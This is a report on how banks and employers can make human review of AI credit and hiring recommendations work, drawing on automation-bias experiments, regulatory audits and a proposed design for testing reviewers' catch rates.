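How much work an override should take depends on which mistake the bank's officers make more often. If they override too many sound recommendations, the software can require them to name the document that contradicts the model. If they accept too many wrong ones, overriding shouldn't take longer than accepting. The software could require officers to enter the monthly income from the bank statement for either decision, so that they can't avoid the check by clicking "accept".

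### Errors that are too harsh

How much work a reviewer must do before accepting an output could also depend on the direction of the likely error. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) describes a study in which 1,339 Greek teachers reviewed a student's exercise that had received 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw work that deserved an 8, so the mark was too harsh, and others saw work that deserved a 2, so it was too generous. The researchers told each teacher that either a colleague or an AI system had given the mark. A list showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so teachers could work out the fair mark by counting.

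| Average distance from the fair mark after the teacher's review | Mark attributed to a colleague | Mark attributed to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Original mark too harsh | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Original mark too generous | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

Teachers corrected overly harsh marks less fully when they thought the marks came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the AI label increased the remaining error by 0.3 points, or 22%. The label made no significant difference for overly generous marks. But the remaining errors were larger for generous marks under either label, so a school that worried only about harsh AI marks would overlook the larger errors.

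Teachers who rated the grader as more competent left harsh marks further from the fair mark. Goulas and colleagues suggest that people may take strictness as a sign of competence, but they collected these ratings only after the teachers had chosen their marks. The effect of the AI label also seemed stronger among teachers confident with technology, though the group comparisons are uncertain. In the emissions experiment, people with favourable views of AI accepted more wrong figures. A bank therefore shouldn't assume that its most enthusiastic AI users will be its best reviewers.

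In lending, the harsh error is a wrong refusal. If loan officers behave like these teachers, they will accept the model's refusal of the florist when they would have challenged the same refusal from a colleague. This matters because wrong refusals, unlike wrong approvals, are rarely discovered later. The developer could require officers to record a fact from the file before they accept a refusal. The case for this step extrapolates from marking to lending, so the developer should measure c separately for refusals and approvals before adding it.

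### Time, software and staffing

None of these experiments assigned people different amounts of time, so they can't show how long a review should take. In the emissions experiment, people who took longer caught more wrong figures but also rejected more right ones, after adjusting for other differences. They spent about 55 seconds on each figure, whether it was right or wrong. In the fact-checking experiment, people spent about 40% less time on statements the AI rated 100% likely to be true than on those it rated 50% likely.

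A rule such as "spend at least five minutes on each file" is therefore hard to justify, especially since some of Manzey's students looked at the right readings without taking them in. It makes more sense to base the time on what the check requires. If going through a full year of accounts takes 20 minutes, doing it for the 100 seasonal refusals in every 1,000 files takes about 33 hours, compared with 333 hours for all 1,000.

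The developer can build much of the procedure into its software, but some of it depends on the bank.

| Choice | What the developer's software can do | What the bank has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Which cases go to a person | Send officers known weak groups, uncertain outputs and a random sample | A decision on whether the remaining cases can go ahead without review |
| Whether the officer judges first | Hide the recommendation until the officer enters an answer | A second officer, if disagreements need a tie-breaker |
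| How much work an override takes | Ask for the same evidence to accept or override | Authority to override without unnecessary approvals |
| How much time each case gets | Record the time taken and limit how many files enter the queue | Enough officers, and targets that leave time for the checks |

A manual can specify all of this, and Article 26 of the AI Act will require the bank to take measures to follow it. But if the recommendation is already on the screen, an instruction to judge first can't stop the officer from looking at it. Software can hide the recommendation until the officer enters a decision, although a hurried officer might type "approve" every time just to reveal it. The bank could find that habit in the software's records, but it would then have to act on it.

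Some banks will feed the model's recommendations into their own loan software. The developer then controls none of the screens, so it has to explain in the manual what the bank's programmers need to build. In either case, the developer should state staffing needs as numbers, for example "allow 20 minutes for each seasonal refusal, or about 33 hours per 1,000 applications". The bank's managers can then check whether their daily targets leave enough time for review.

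## Telling reviewers when to override in hiring and lending

A loan officer who has the time and documents to check a model's refusal still has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough to override it. The developer can leave that to the officer's judgement or write down what counts as a good reason. A European experiment with bankers and recruiters suggests that judgement alone is unreliable, even when people know what is wrong with the model.

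### Bankers and recruiters with a biased model

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the experiment, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*. First, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany played the applicants. They added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes, which represented job performance. They also decided how much they would pay back if a lender gave them 100 points and an investment turned these into 300, which represented borrowing.

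The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used each applicant's age, education, income, interview score, gender and nationality. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality. The generic models gave men much better grades than women, and Germans somewhat better grades than Italians.

In summer 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in the two countries each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third had no AI, a third saw grades from a fair model, and a third saw grades from a generic model. Recruiters earned money for each sum their chosen applicant had solved, and bankers received what their chosen borrower had paid back.

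Everyone with a generic model read that it took gender and nationality into account, so relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They saw how much weight it gave to each characteristic and, for every pair, separate grades for gender and nationality, such as two plus signs beside "male" and two minus signs beside "female". People with a fair model read that relying on it would ensure they did not discriminate on these grounds.

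Participants followed the generic model as much as the fair one, but neither had much influence. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two levels higher than the other's, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The generic model's bias still affected their choices. Participants with this model chose Italians less often than participants without AI did. The effect on gender is less clear. Participants without AI favoured women overall, and this preference disappeared with the fair model. Gaudeul and colleagues' conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, reports that the generic model turned this preference into discrimination against women, but one analysis in their longer report suggests that the preference only shrank.

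Participants rated the two kinds of model as equally fair, despite what they had read. How much they said they had relied on the model also had no significant relationship with how often they followed it. A developer therefore can't find out whether a warning works by asking reviewers if they took it into account.

### What the experiment shows about disclosing a limitation

A clear disclosure was not enough to keep the model's bias out of people's decisions. But the experiment had no group that used a generic model without the disclosure, so it can't show that the disclosure had no effect. People might have followed the model more without it.

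The disclosure also didn't tell people what to do. A recruiter who saw a man with a better overall grade had to work out whether he would still be ahead without the grades for gender and nationality. The developer could have told recruiters to ignore those two grades and compare the other four, or given them the fair model. The fair models were less accurate, though, at about 85% compared with about 92% for the generic ones.

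Many participants may not have seen the bias as a fault. Before they saw any applicants, only 17% rated gender irrelevant to their choice, and 10% rated nationality irrelevant. Their pay also gave them a reason to follow the biased model, as the table shows.

| Average result | No AI | Fair model | Generic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points repaid by borrowers the bankers chose | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
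| Points repaid by borrowers the model recommended | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |
| Sums solved by applicants the recruiters chose | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Sums solved by applicants the model recommended | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

The generic model's recommendations were the most profitable. Always following them would have earned a banker about 43 cents more on average, and a recruiter about 84 cents. These amounts are small, but a participant who resisted the biased model usually lost money by doing so. Banks can face the same conflict, because discrimination can be profitable and still be illegal.

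The result may therefore not apply to warnings about accuracy. If a loan officer catches that a florist was wrongly refused, the florist gets a loan and the bank gets a good customer, so nobody has a reason to ignore the warning.

The task was also much simpler than real hiring or lending. Participants saw only the facts the models had used, and couldn't ask for a payslip or speak to an applicant. Without AI, they did no better than chance. The experiment therefore shows what reviewers do when they have little basis for an override, rather than how well they use good evidence.

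### Overrides that follow personal preferences

Participants rejected many recommendations, but their overrides partly reflected their own preferences rather than healthy scepticism. Before choosing, they had stated which kinds of applicant they favoured, and both Germans and Italians tended to prefer their own nationality. The more strongly people had said they preferred one nationality or gender, the more often they chose it, with or without AI.

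Gaudeul and colleagues also considered whether an accurate, unbiased model could make this worse. Suppose a woman would produce work worth 7 and a man work worth 6, and a prejudiced recruiter hires the man unless the woman's work is worth at least 2 more. Without the model, the recruiter might misjudge their work as worth 8 and 5 and hire the woman, but an accurate model would reveal the true difference of 1, and the recruiter would hire the man. The experiment showed no sign of this effect, because people's preferences influenced their choices about as much with AI as without it.

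The researchers then interviewed 13 of the participants, who generally put their employer's interests first. One banker said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Some would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it suited their company's strategy. Thirteen volunteers can't represent the whole profession, but their answers suggest that reviewers would be more likely to follow an override rule if it were the bank's own policy than if it were advice in a developer's manual.

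The interviewees also wanted clearer guidance on when to override. They believed they were better than AI at judging an applicant's particular situation and "soft" qualities. One banker described departing from an AI's risk estimate after speaking to the customer and judging their credibility. Guidance has to cover this kind of reason, because a conversation can reveal a fact the model lacks or can leave the officer with only a good or bad impression.

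### German and Turkish applicants

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc proposed the term "selective adherence" for people's tendency to follow an algorithm's advice more often when it matches their stereotypes. Participants in their work were more likely to follow negative advice about people from a negatively stereotyped minority, according to *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024).

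Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach looked for the same behaviour in hiring. They asked 260 German speakers, most with no human resources experience, to review eight applicants for each of two technology jobs. A supposed algorithm had scored every applicant out of 100, and participants could change the scores. Two applicants for each job had Turkish names and photographs. Half the participants saw a biased version of the algorithm's scoring, which rated these two about ten points lower than equally qualified Germans and never put them on the final shortlist.

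Nobody told participants about the bias, and only 41% of those who saw the biased version later reported that it favoured Germans. Of those who saw the unbiased version, 12% reported the same bias. Still, participants changed the biased scores by 11.8 points on average, compared with 9.5 for the unbiased scores. The average corrections imply that they narrowed the gap between the Turkish applicants and equally qualified Germans from ten points to about four.

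Some people therefore seem to have corrected individual scores without recognising the pattern. They could do this because the applicants' qualifications were on the screen, whereas nothing about the applicants in the Joint Research Centre experiment clearly showed who would solve more sums. The two experiments differ too much for a strict comparison, but they are consistent with the idea that evidence about the individual applicant helps a reviewer more than knowing that the model is biased.

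The study offers only weak evidence of selective adherence. The researchers compared three measures of attitudes towards Turkish people with the size of the corrections for each job. Only one of the six comparisons was significant, and that relationship was weak. People with more negative feelings towards Turkish people were also less likely to report the bias, but these feelings explained only about 5% of the variation.

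### When either choice looks reasonable

People followed biased advice much more closely in a University of Washington study, *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025). The study asked 528 people in the United States to screen CVs for 16 occupations, and analysed 1,526 of their decisions. For each decision, participants had four minutes to choose three of five applicants to interview. Four applicants were about equally qualified men, two White and two from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and the fifth applicant was clearly unqualified.

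The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations to control how biased they were, and didn't tell participants about the bias. The table shows the results for high-status jobs, such as construction manager or nurse practitioner.

| Simulated AI | Share of recommendations favouring White applicants | How often people chose mostly White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 49% |
| Unbiased | 50% | 49% |
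| Moderate bias towards White applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards White applicants | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards the other group | 0% | 9% |

The AI's recommendations still influenced people who later called them poor. When the AI recommended only non-White applicants for high-status jobs, these people were about 45 percentage points less likely to choose mostly White applicants than they were without AI. This result comes from an exploratory analysis and needs confirmation.

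The four main applicants were equally qualified, so a careful recruiter could read all the CVs and find no reason to override any single AI recommendation. Like other pattern errors, this bias shows only in the totals, so an override rule for individual files can't correct it.

Some participants took an implicit association test before choosing applicants, and others took it afterward. The test, which is similar to those used in workplace bias training, measures how quickly people associate racial groups with high or low status. Wilson and colleagues report that taking it first could increase the selection of applicants who don't fit racial stereotypes by 13%. But none of the direct comparisons between the two groups was statistically significant, so there is too little evidence for a developer to recommend the test as a remedy.

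### An override rule for the credit model

Gaudeul and colleagues recommend instructions on when, why and how to override, and written explanations for overrides. The developer of the bank's credit model could give officers a rule like this:

1. Start from the model's recommendation. On every file you review, compare the income the model used with the bank statement. If the model refuses a seasonal business, always ask for a full year of accounts.
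2. Override the model if a document shows that it used a wrong figure or lacked an important fact, such as a new salary, and the decision would change under the bank's lending criteria. Also override a seasonal refusal if the year's income covers the repayments and the applicant meets the other criteria.
3. Do not override because of your impression of the applicant, a general distrust of the model, or a fact that the model has already used correctly. Never rely on gender or nationality, or on a substitute such as the applicant's name.
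4. Whether you accept or override, record which documents you checked and the figures you found. For an override, also record which reason in point 2 applies.
5. If something else suggests that the model is wrong, send the file to a senior officer and describe what you found.

The developer should use its test data to decide which evidence belongs in point 2. If all errors are equally serious, a type of evidence justifies an override only when more than half of the recommendations it contradicts are wrong. In the earlier example of low-income applicants, 16 of the 24 refusals contradicted by a payslip were wrong, so the payslip qualifies. An overdue tax bill doesn't qualify by itself, because 60% of the approvals of applicants who had one were right.

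Point 1 requires the same checks for everyone because an officer could otherwise apply a fair rule unfairly. Suppose the model wrongly refuses 20 German florists and 20 Italian florists, and a full year of accounts would reveal every mistake. An officer asks 16 of the Germans but only 8 of the Italians for their accounts, then overrides whenever the accounts justify it. All 24 overrides are correct and well documented, yet twice as many Germans as Italians get loans. The bank would miss this if it examined only the overrides, so officers also have to record their checks when they accept a refusal.

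Excluding impressions will block some good overrides. The Allegheny call workers, for example, prevented errors partly by using what they heard on the phone. But personal preferences can easily influence an impression, and nobody can check it later. The officer can often get firmer evidence instead. If a florist says on the phone that she has won a large contract, the officer can ask for a copy.

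The bank can lose some good overrides and still benefit. The officer in the original example fixed 30 errors and created 45, so the bank made 115 wrong decisions per 1,000. If the rule prevented 10 of the good overrides and 25 of the bad ones, the officer would fix 20 errors and create 20. The bank would then make 100 wrong decisions, the same as with no officer. The officer would improve on the model only if the seasonal check caught additional errors.

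Point 5 protects the careful officer who finds errors that the developer doesn't know about. A strict list of permitted reasons would force this officer to accept those errors. But the bank needs enough senior officers to handle the referrals.

### Which parts of the rule have evidence

The hiring and lending experiments described above did not test written override criteria. Some parts of the rule have support from other tasks.

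| Part of the rule | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Start from the model and depart from it only for information it lacked | Reduced errors by 34% when people forecast demand, but those were numerical estimates, not approvals and refusals |
| Name the kind of case in which the model fails | Helped people classify woodpeckers, but not fake hotel reviews |
| Exclude impressions and personal characteristics | Untested in these experiments |
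| Record a figure from a document | Making people type the correct value before rejecting an AI's figure lowered both c and f, but the experiment didn't require the same work for accepting one |
| Send other doubts to a senior officer | A second person improved accuracy in calculations from earlier data, but neither person had seen the AI's answer |

Having to write down their reasons may not make officers more careful, since the recruiters in Kupfer and colleagues' experiment did not choose significantly better after reading that they would have to explain their reasoning. The bank can still use the written reasons to check whether officers asked German and Italian florists for accounts equally often.

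## What audits of lenders and employers find about human review

Regulators and researchers have also examined how real employers and lenders review automated recommendations. Unlike participants in the hiring and lending experiments, these reviewers may have a backlog of applications and a manager setting targets. An instruction can fail because the developer wrote nothing useful, because the deployer did not pass it on, or because the reviewer lacked the time, authority or motivation to follow it.

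The strongest evidence is of reviewers who lacked time, authority or motivation. There are also clear examples of organisations that gave reviewers no useful guidance. There is less evidence of guidance getting lost between the developer and the reviewer, because no investigation followed a particular instruction from one to the other.

### What developers of hiring software told recruiters

Between August 2023 and May 2024, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), carried out voluntary audits of organisations that develop or supply AI tools for finding, screening and selecting job applicants. The auditors read policies, interviewed privacy and technical staff, and checked documents such as system specifications. According to the ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024), the developers intended the tools to support recruiters' decisions, not to replace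 them. Most tools produced grades or "fit" scores, or suggested a candidate's skills or traits, for a recruiter to consider.

One developer had built a large database of candidates from job networking sites, and its AI search tool suggested people for each vacancy. The developer did not check the tool's results. It expected recruiters to report unsuitable suggestions, but had not made this clear to them or given them a way to do it. The ICO recommended that the developer check the results itself and let recruiters report errors.

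A clear request to recruiters would have solved only part of the problem, because a recruiter can notice an unsuitable candidate in the search results but not a suitable one the tool left out.

Some developers did better by checking both a random sample of the grades their tool gave to written applications and the grades that recruiters had changed. Changed grades can reveal only weaknesses that recruiters have already noticed, but the random sample can reveal others.

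The ICO also found that when developers had their own staff formally review outputs, they trained those staff in what to check and how to record problems. Where review was informal, staff typically had no training and reviewed less consistently and thoroughly. This is the closest the audits come to comparing reviewers with and without instructions. But a company that trains its reviewers probably takes review more seriously in other ways too, so the training may not explain the difference.

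The auditors advised developers to state the intended use in contracts, marketing and training materials, and to document when people may override the algorithm. They made 296 recommendations in total, including some on security and privacy. Developers accepted 97% in full and the rest in part. That shows they were willing to change their practices, but the auditors did not examine whether the customers' recruiters then caught more errors.

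### Managers who reject low scores at a glance

The ICO next turned to the customers, and more than 30 employers discussed their use of automated recruitment with it between March 2025 and January 2026. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* describes this work as "voluntary engagement, not an audit or investigation".

The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the same report, finds that managers with many applications often seemed unlikely to look at the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates, so in practice the tool was rejecting those candidates. Most of the employers nevertheless believed that their tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers reviewed the scores and chose who advanced.

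In one case study, a tool rates candidates red, amber or green, and the manager can also read their answers. The manager was trained to review all the scores but concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. In the ICO's view, the tool alone has decided to reject the red candidates, even though the manager clicked to reject them.

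This case is the most direct evidence that an instruction can reach a reviewer and still fail. The manager had the training and the candidates' answers, so they probably lacked time or motivation. The ICO doesn't explain why the manager behaved this way, identify the employer, or say who wrote the training.

One explanation is the number of applications. The ICO's *Key findings* gives the example of a company that receives about 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate jobs. Spending five minutes on each would take one person about 833 hours, or nearly 21 working weeks. Employers buy these tools largely to avoid that work. A manager with plenty of good candidates rated green also has little reason to look through those rated red.

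This habit can make a review look better than it is, because the employer sees the bad hires that the manager prevented but not the suitable applicants who were rejected. Suppose a tool wrongly rates 40 unsuitable applicants green and 40 suitable ones red. A manager who reads only the green applications carefully might catch 24 of the 40 wrong green ratings and none of the wrong red ones. The catch rate c is then 60% for green ratings, zero for red ratings and 30% overall.

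"Review all the scores" is also a weak instruction, because a manager can comply by glancing at each score. The developer could instead ask the manager to read the answers of 20 randomly chosen candidates whom the tool rated red, with the colours hidden. At five minutes each, this would take under two hours and might reveal whether the tool was rejecting many suitable people. But it would not give every rejected candidate a human review.

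That distinction matters in UK law, which treats a decision as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in it. The ICO's test is whether someone with the authority, discretion and competence to change the result can really influence it before it takes effect. Employers can either provide such a review for every candidate or apply the legal safeguards for automated decisions. *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026), published on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, notes that the regulator signalled possible enforcement against organisations that do not comply.

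The ICO also expects developers to review the design and marketing of their tools, which may mean writing new guidance for customers. This could help an employer that has misunderstood what counts as human review, but it would probably be less help to the manager in the case study, whose training already covered that.

The ICO examined the employers' processes, not the outcomes for applicants, and published no figures on how often managers disagreed with a score. Its findings therefore don't show how many good candidates employers lost.

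### New York's audits leave out the reviewer

New York City's hiring-algorithm law, Local Law 144, covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" a person's discretion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that, under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgement. An employer that believes its managers weigh several factors equally may therefore conclude that the law doesn't apply, though the British findings suggest that such beliefs are often wrong.

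Employers covered by the law must have an independent auditor examine the tool for bias every year, and they must publish a summary and notify candidates. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law, notes that these audits measure only disparate impact, or unequal results between groups, and only by race and gender. An employer could therefore publish an audit showing no disparate impact even if its managers accepted every recommendation without reviewing it.

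The New York State Comptroller examined how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and, according to DLA Piper, called the enforcement system "ineffective". Auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% never reached the DCWP, the department responsible for enforcement. The department had found one problem in the 32 published bias audits it checked, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

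The department agreed to most of the recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of hiring tools where appropriate. A demonstration could show an inspector what a manager sees, but not how the manager handles applications after reviewing hundreds of them. As DLA Piper describes it, the Comptroller's audit covered complaints and compliance checks, so it provides no evidence about how well managers review recommendations.

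### Who can override in German consumer lending

At some German banks, the employee who meets the customer usually can't override a clear refusal. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin, covers consumer loans of up to about €1 million and describes 13 interviews with 19 experts. Ten of the experts worked for lenders, and the others included debt advisers, researchers, and representatives of the credit agency Schufa and the financial regulator BaFin.

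The interviewees described systems that follow fixed rules set by the bank's management rather than learning from data. A green light means approve, a red light means refuse, and a yellow light sends the application to a risk analyst. The fuller German report, *Human in the Loop im Feld Kreditvergabe* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025), explains that front-desk staff have practically no discretion when the light is green or red. They can look up the score behind the light, but the software doesn't show it automatically and they rarely check. Someone at a higher level reviews a refusal only if staff identify it as an exception or the customer asks for a review.

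Risk analysts, by contrast, usually decide one or two cases a day, have all the information available to the bank, and can depart from the system's rating.

If the florist's bank worked this way, the developer's warning about seasonal businesses would have to reach the front desk. An employee there couldn't approve the loan, but the warning might prompt them to refer the refusal as an exception. If only the risk analysts had the warning, the florist's file might never reach them. Article 26 of the AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to give reviewers the necessary authority, but the developer could also design the software to show seasonal refusals as yellow, so that they go to an analyst even if the front desk doesn't spot them.

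Staff do find ways around the system in unusual cases. One adviser described a customer whose severance payment would cover the ten months until his pension started, but the system treated him as having no income. In another case, a colleague told the adviser to process a home loan manually for parents on parental leave. Both cases resemble the missing-input errors described earlier.

The same adviser also said that discretion sometimes did harm, as when credit staff refused a business customer because another company in the same industry had once defaulted. These examples are recollections rather than a count of overrides, so they don't show whether staff fixed more errors than they created.

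Many employees also didn't understand the system they used. Some called it AI although it followed fixed rules, and some overestimated what it could do. HIIG's English summary, *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), warns that such misunderstandings can lead staff to accept recommendations uncritically or question them too much. It recommends regular training on how the systems work and their limits.

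This is the best evidence that guidance gets lost inside the deployer. The bank's managers had set the rules and its technical staff had implemented them, so someone presumably knew how the system worked. But the interviews don't show whether anyone had written that down for the front-desk staff. Züger and colleagues also caution that they conducted a limited number of interviews and that other lenders may work differently.

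Better information would help these employees only if they could act on it. If the bank allows it, an employee who learns that the system can't handle severance payments can start a manual process or refer the refusal. Otherwise, the employee can only explain the refusal to the customer more accurately.

### Underwriters without an override policy

Earnest, an American student lender, allegedly gave its staff too much freedom to override decisions. In July 2025, Massachusetts announced that Earnest would pay $2.5 million to settle allegations about its lending (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Earnest denied the allegations. The details come from the settlement, the office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*.

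Earnest was both the developer and the deployer of its models, which scored applicants and recommended whether to approve a loan and at what interest rate. Its written policy allowed exceptions only with the approval of a senior credit officer or committee. In practice, until 2018, underwriters (the staff who assess applications) could override the models on their own. Earnest had no written policy on how to decide exceptions and no established way of recording them.

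The lender gave underwriters a five-page list of factors to consider, but no policy on how to balance them. An underwriter could, for example, offer a lower rate to an applicant who worked at a top law firm, even if the model's score indicated a higher one. A single adjustment could move an applicant across the approval threshold. In internal messages, staff were sometimes unsure whether to approve an application, discussed individual underwriters' biases and worried that underwriters were misapplying adjustments. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, some applicants with similar finances received different decisions.

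The five-page list covered what underwriters should consider, but not which facts justified an override. Interviewees in the Joint Research Centre experiment wanted clearer guidance on the same question.

Clearer writing might not have been enough, though, because Earnest's policy on exceptions was already clear and underwriters worked around it. Earnest also required a written certification that any new lending criterion complied with its fair-lending policy, but its compliance officer never received one.

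The underwriters' decisions may also have affected later automated decisions. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleges that Earnest designed its model for new student loans partly or wholly to reproduce earlier decisions on refinancing. Similarly, if a developer uses reviewers' overrides to improve a model and treats every override as a correction, the next model may learn the reviewers' mistakes.

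Staff also had trouble explaining refusals. When they refused an application manually, they had to choose reasons from a menu that didn't include everything the models used, such as certain facts about the applicant's education. If the real reason was missing, they chose another. At times, Earnest's software couldn't produce a specific reason for a model's refusal, so an employee had to supply one without knowing why the model had refused the application. A developer that asks loan officers to choose an override reason from a menu should therefore let them enter one that isn't listed, so that they can record the real reason.

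Under the settlement, Earnest must train underwriters in fair-lending law, review their decisions every year, and introduce controls to prevent discriminatory overrides. It must also document every decision in which an underwriter judges creditworthiness and keep those records for at least four years.

These measures address fairness and consistency. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office did not report whether the overrides made lending decisions more or less accurate. But Earnest must also keep the model's prediction for each application, a record of how it used that prediction, the final decision and the repayment history of any loan. With those records, it could check how often borrowers defaulted after an underwriter overrode the model to approve them.

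### What supervisors ask banks to track

Bank supervisors have been interested in such records for decades. A 1997 bulletin on credit scoring from the OCC, the US federal regulator of national banks, called for attention to how overrides perform, as do the Basel Committee's rules. The OCC explained that its examiners had found excessive overrides, staff without enough training to monitor the models, and information systems that made monitoring difficult.

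Overrides can also expand access to credit, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's explanatory article *Overrides and Second Review Process*. But frequent overrides suggest the scoring system doesn't match the lender's policies, and inconsistent ones may lead to unlawful discrimination. A bank with many overrides may therefore need the credit model's developer to provide a different model or cut-off more than a better manual.

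Override records show only some of the reviewer's mistakes. Suppose officers turn 50 of the model's refusals into approvals and five of the borrowers default. If the bank breaks even at a default rate of 12%, those 50 loans make money overall. But the records don't show how many other wrong refusals the officers missed.

An officer who never overrides anything leaves no bad overrides for a supervisor to find, but this is the behaviour that worried the ICO. A bank that responds to criticism of excessive overrides by discouraging all of them could replace one problem with the other. One expert told Züger and colleagues that supervisors increasingly seemed to prefer automated processes to human discretion.

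Supervisors are also changing their approach to discrimination. In July 2025, the OCC removed all references to disparate impact from *Fair Lending* (2023), a handbook for bank examinations. The Earnest settlement, announced the same month, requires the company to test its models for fair lending and monitor underwriters' decisions. A developer with customers in several places can't assume those customers all track the same things.

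### Why audits can't show whether instructions work

None of these investigations measured a catch rate. To measure one, an auditor would need to know which recommendations were wrong, including those that reviewers accepted. Lenders rarely learn whether a refused applicant would have repaid, and employers rarely learn how a rejected candidate would have performed.

The investigations also couldn't isolate the effect of instructions, because none compared similar reviewers who differed only in their instructions. Comparing a lender's decisions over time wouldn't isolate it either. Earnest, for example, removed a disputed variable from its refinancing model in September 2017, and its underwriters could override the model until 2018. If its lending decisions later improved, the company would struggle to tell which change was responsible.

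The cases also don't show how common each failure is. The developers and employers that spoke to the ICO did so voluntarily, so they may be more careful than average. Earnest's case became public through a state investigation, so Earnest may be less careful than average.

If the florist's refusal goes only to an employee who can neither override it nor refer it, even a well-written warning about seasonal businesses will have no effect, and the developer may wrongly blame the wording. Before rewriting the warning, the developer should ask the bank who can overturn a refusal, how long that person has for each file, and what guidance they actually receive.

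## Testing the instructions before release and checking them in use

A developer can measure what the audits couldn't, the catch rate, by running an experiment with cases to which it already knows the answers.

### A test with three groups of reviewers

Suppose the developer of the bank's credit model has finished writing the instructions, including the advice about seasonal businesses. To test them, the developer recruits loan officers from several banks and randomly assigns them to three groups, or arms, which all review the same past applications.

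| Arm | What the officers receive | What the arm measures |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | The application file | How often officers decide correctly by themselves |
| AI alone | The file, the model's recommendation and a basic user guide | c and f without the instructions |
| AI with instructions | The same, plus the instructions | c and f with the instructions |

The difference in results between the second and third arms is the effect of the instructions. The first arm helps to explain that effect. Suppose officers with no AI decide correctly on 70% of the files that the model gets wrong, but officers with the AI and no instructions do so on only 40%. Many officers can evidently decide these files correctly but follow the model anyway, so better instructions could help. If officers with no AI also get only 40% right, a warning about over-reliance will achieve little, because the officers lack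 a document or skill they need.

The developer should also calculate how many decisions would be wrong if officers accepted every recommendation. This calculation requires no reviewers, and its result is the baseline that review has to beat under the scoring rule.

Most of the recommendations in the test should be correct. The rest are seeded errors, which are wrong outputs the developer includes to measure the catch rate. Real mistakes from the developer's records are best, because invented ones may be easier or harder to spot. Of the four kinds of error, on-screen and missing-input errors are simple to include if officers can get the documents they would have at work. For pattern errors, the developer can include matched German and Italian applicants and check whether officers treat them alike. The test should leave out hindsight errors because nobody could catch them.

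Some seeded errors should be of kinds the instructions don't mention. If officers catch more wrong refusals of seasonal businesses but fewer errors elsewhere, the description has probably led them to stop checking other files.

The developer also has to decide what counts as wrong. A panel of senior officers could read each complete file beforehand, determine what the bank's lending criteria require, and drop the files on which they disagree. The developer then records c, f and the time per file in each arm, separately for refusals and approvals.

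Asking officers whether they understood the instructions and found them useful doesn't reliably show whether they will catch errors, though it is much easier than running a test. Skitka's participants followed the faulty aid despite knowing better, and Kupfer's warned recruiters rated their own decisions higher but did not make significantly better ones. An officer can pass a quiz on seasonal businesses and still not ask the florist for a year of accounts. A quiz is more useful after the test, to find out why officers missed an error.

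### How many reviewers the test needs

Suppose the developer hopes that its instructions will raise c from 40% to 60%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise that large, using the usual 5% significance level (two-sided). The number of judgements of wrong outputs needed in each arm is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [c₁(1 − c₁) + c₂(1 − c₂)] / (c₂ − c₁)²

where c₁ and c₂ are the two catch rates, 1.96 corresponds to the significance level and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. With 40% and 60%, n is about 95.

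This formula assumes that all judgements are independent, but one officer's judgements are correlated because some officers are more careful than others. If each officer judges m wrong outputs and the correlation between one officer's judgements is ρ, the developer has to multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten wrong outputs per officer and a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 2.8. Each arm then needs about 264 judgements, or 27 officers, for a total of 81 officers.

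Giving each officer more files hardly reduces the number of officers needed. With 20 wrong outputs per officer instead of ten, each arm would still need 23 officers.

The false override rate, f, is harder to measure precisely enough. At the bank, a rise in f of just over two percentage points would cancel a 20-point gain in c. If each officer also judged 30 correct recommendations, with the same correlation of 0.2, the test could measure the change in f only to within about six points either way. It could therefore show that officers catch more errors without showing that the bank makes fewer. The developer could make the estimate more precise by recruiting more officers. It could also have everyone review one batch of files before the third arm reads the instructions, then compare how much each officer changes.

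If each file takes ten minutes, 81 officers reviewing 40 files each will spend a total of 540 hours on the test. The test may overstate the share of errors officers catch at work, because a quarter of its recommendations are wrong, compared with a tenth at work. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed experiments in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When only one cell in ten was cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones, and they missed a smaller share as cancerous cells became more common.

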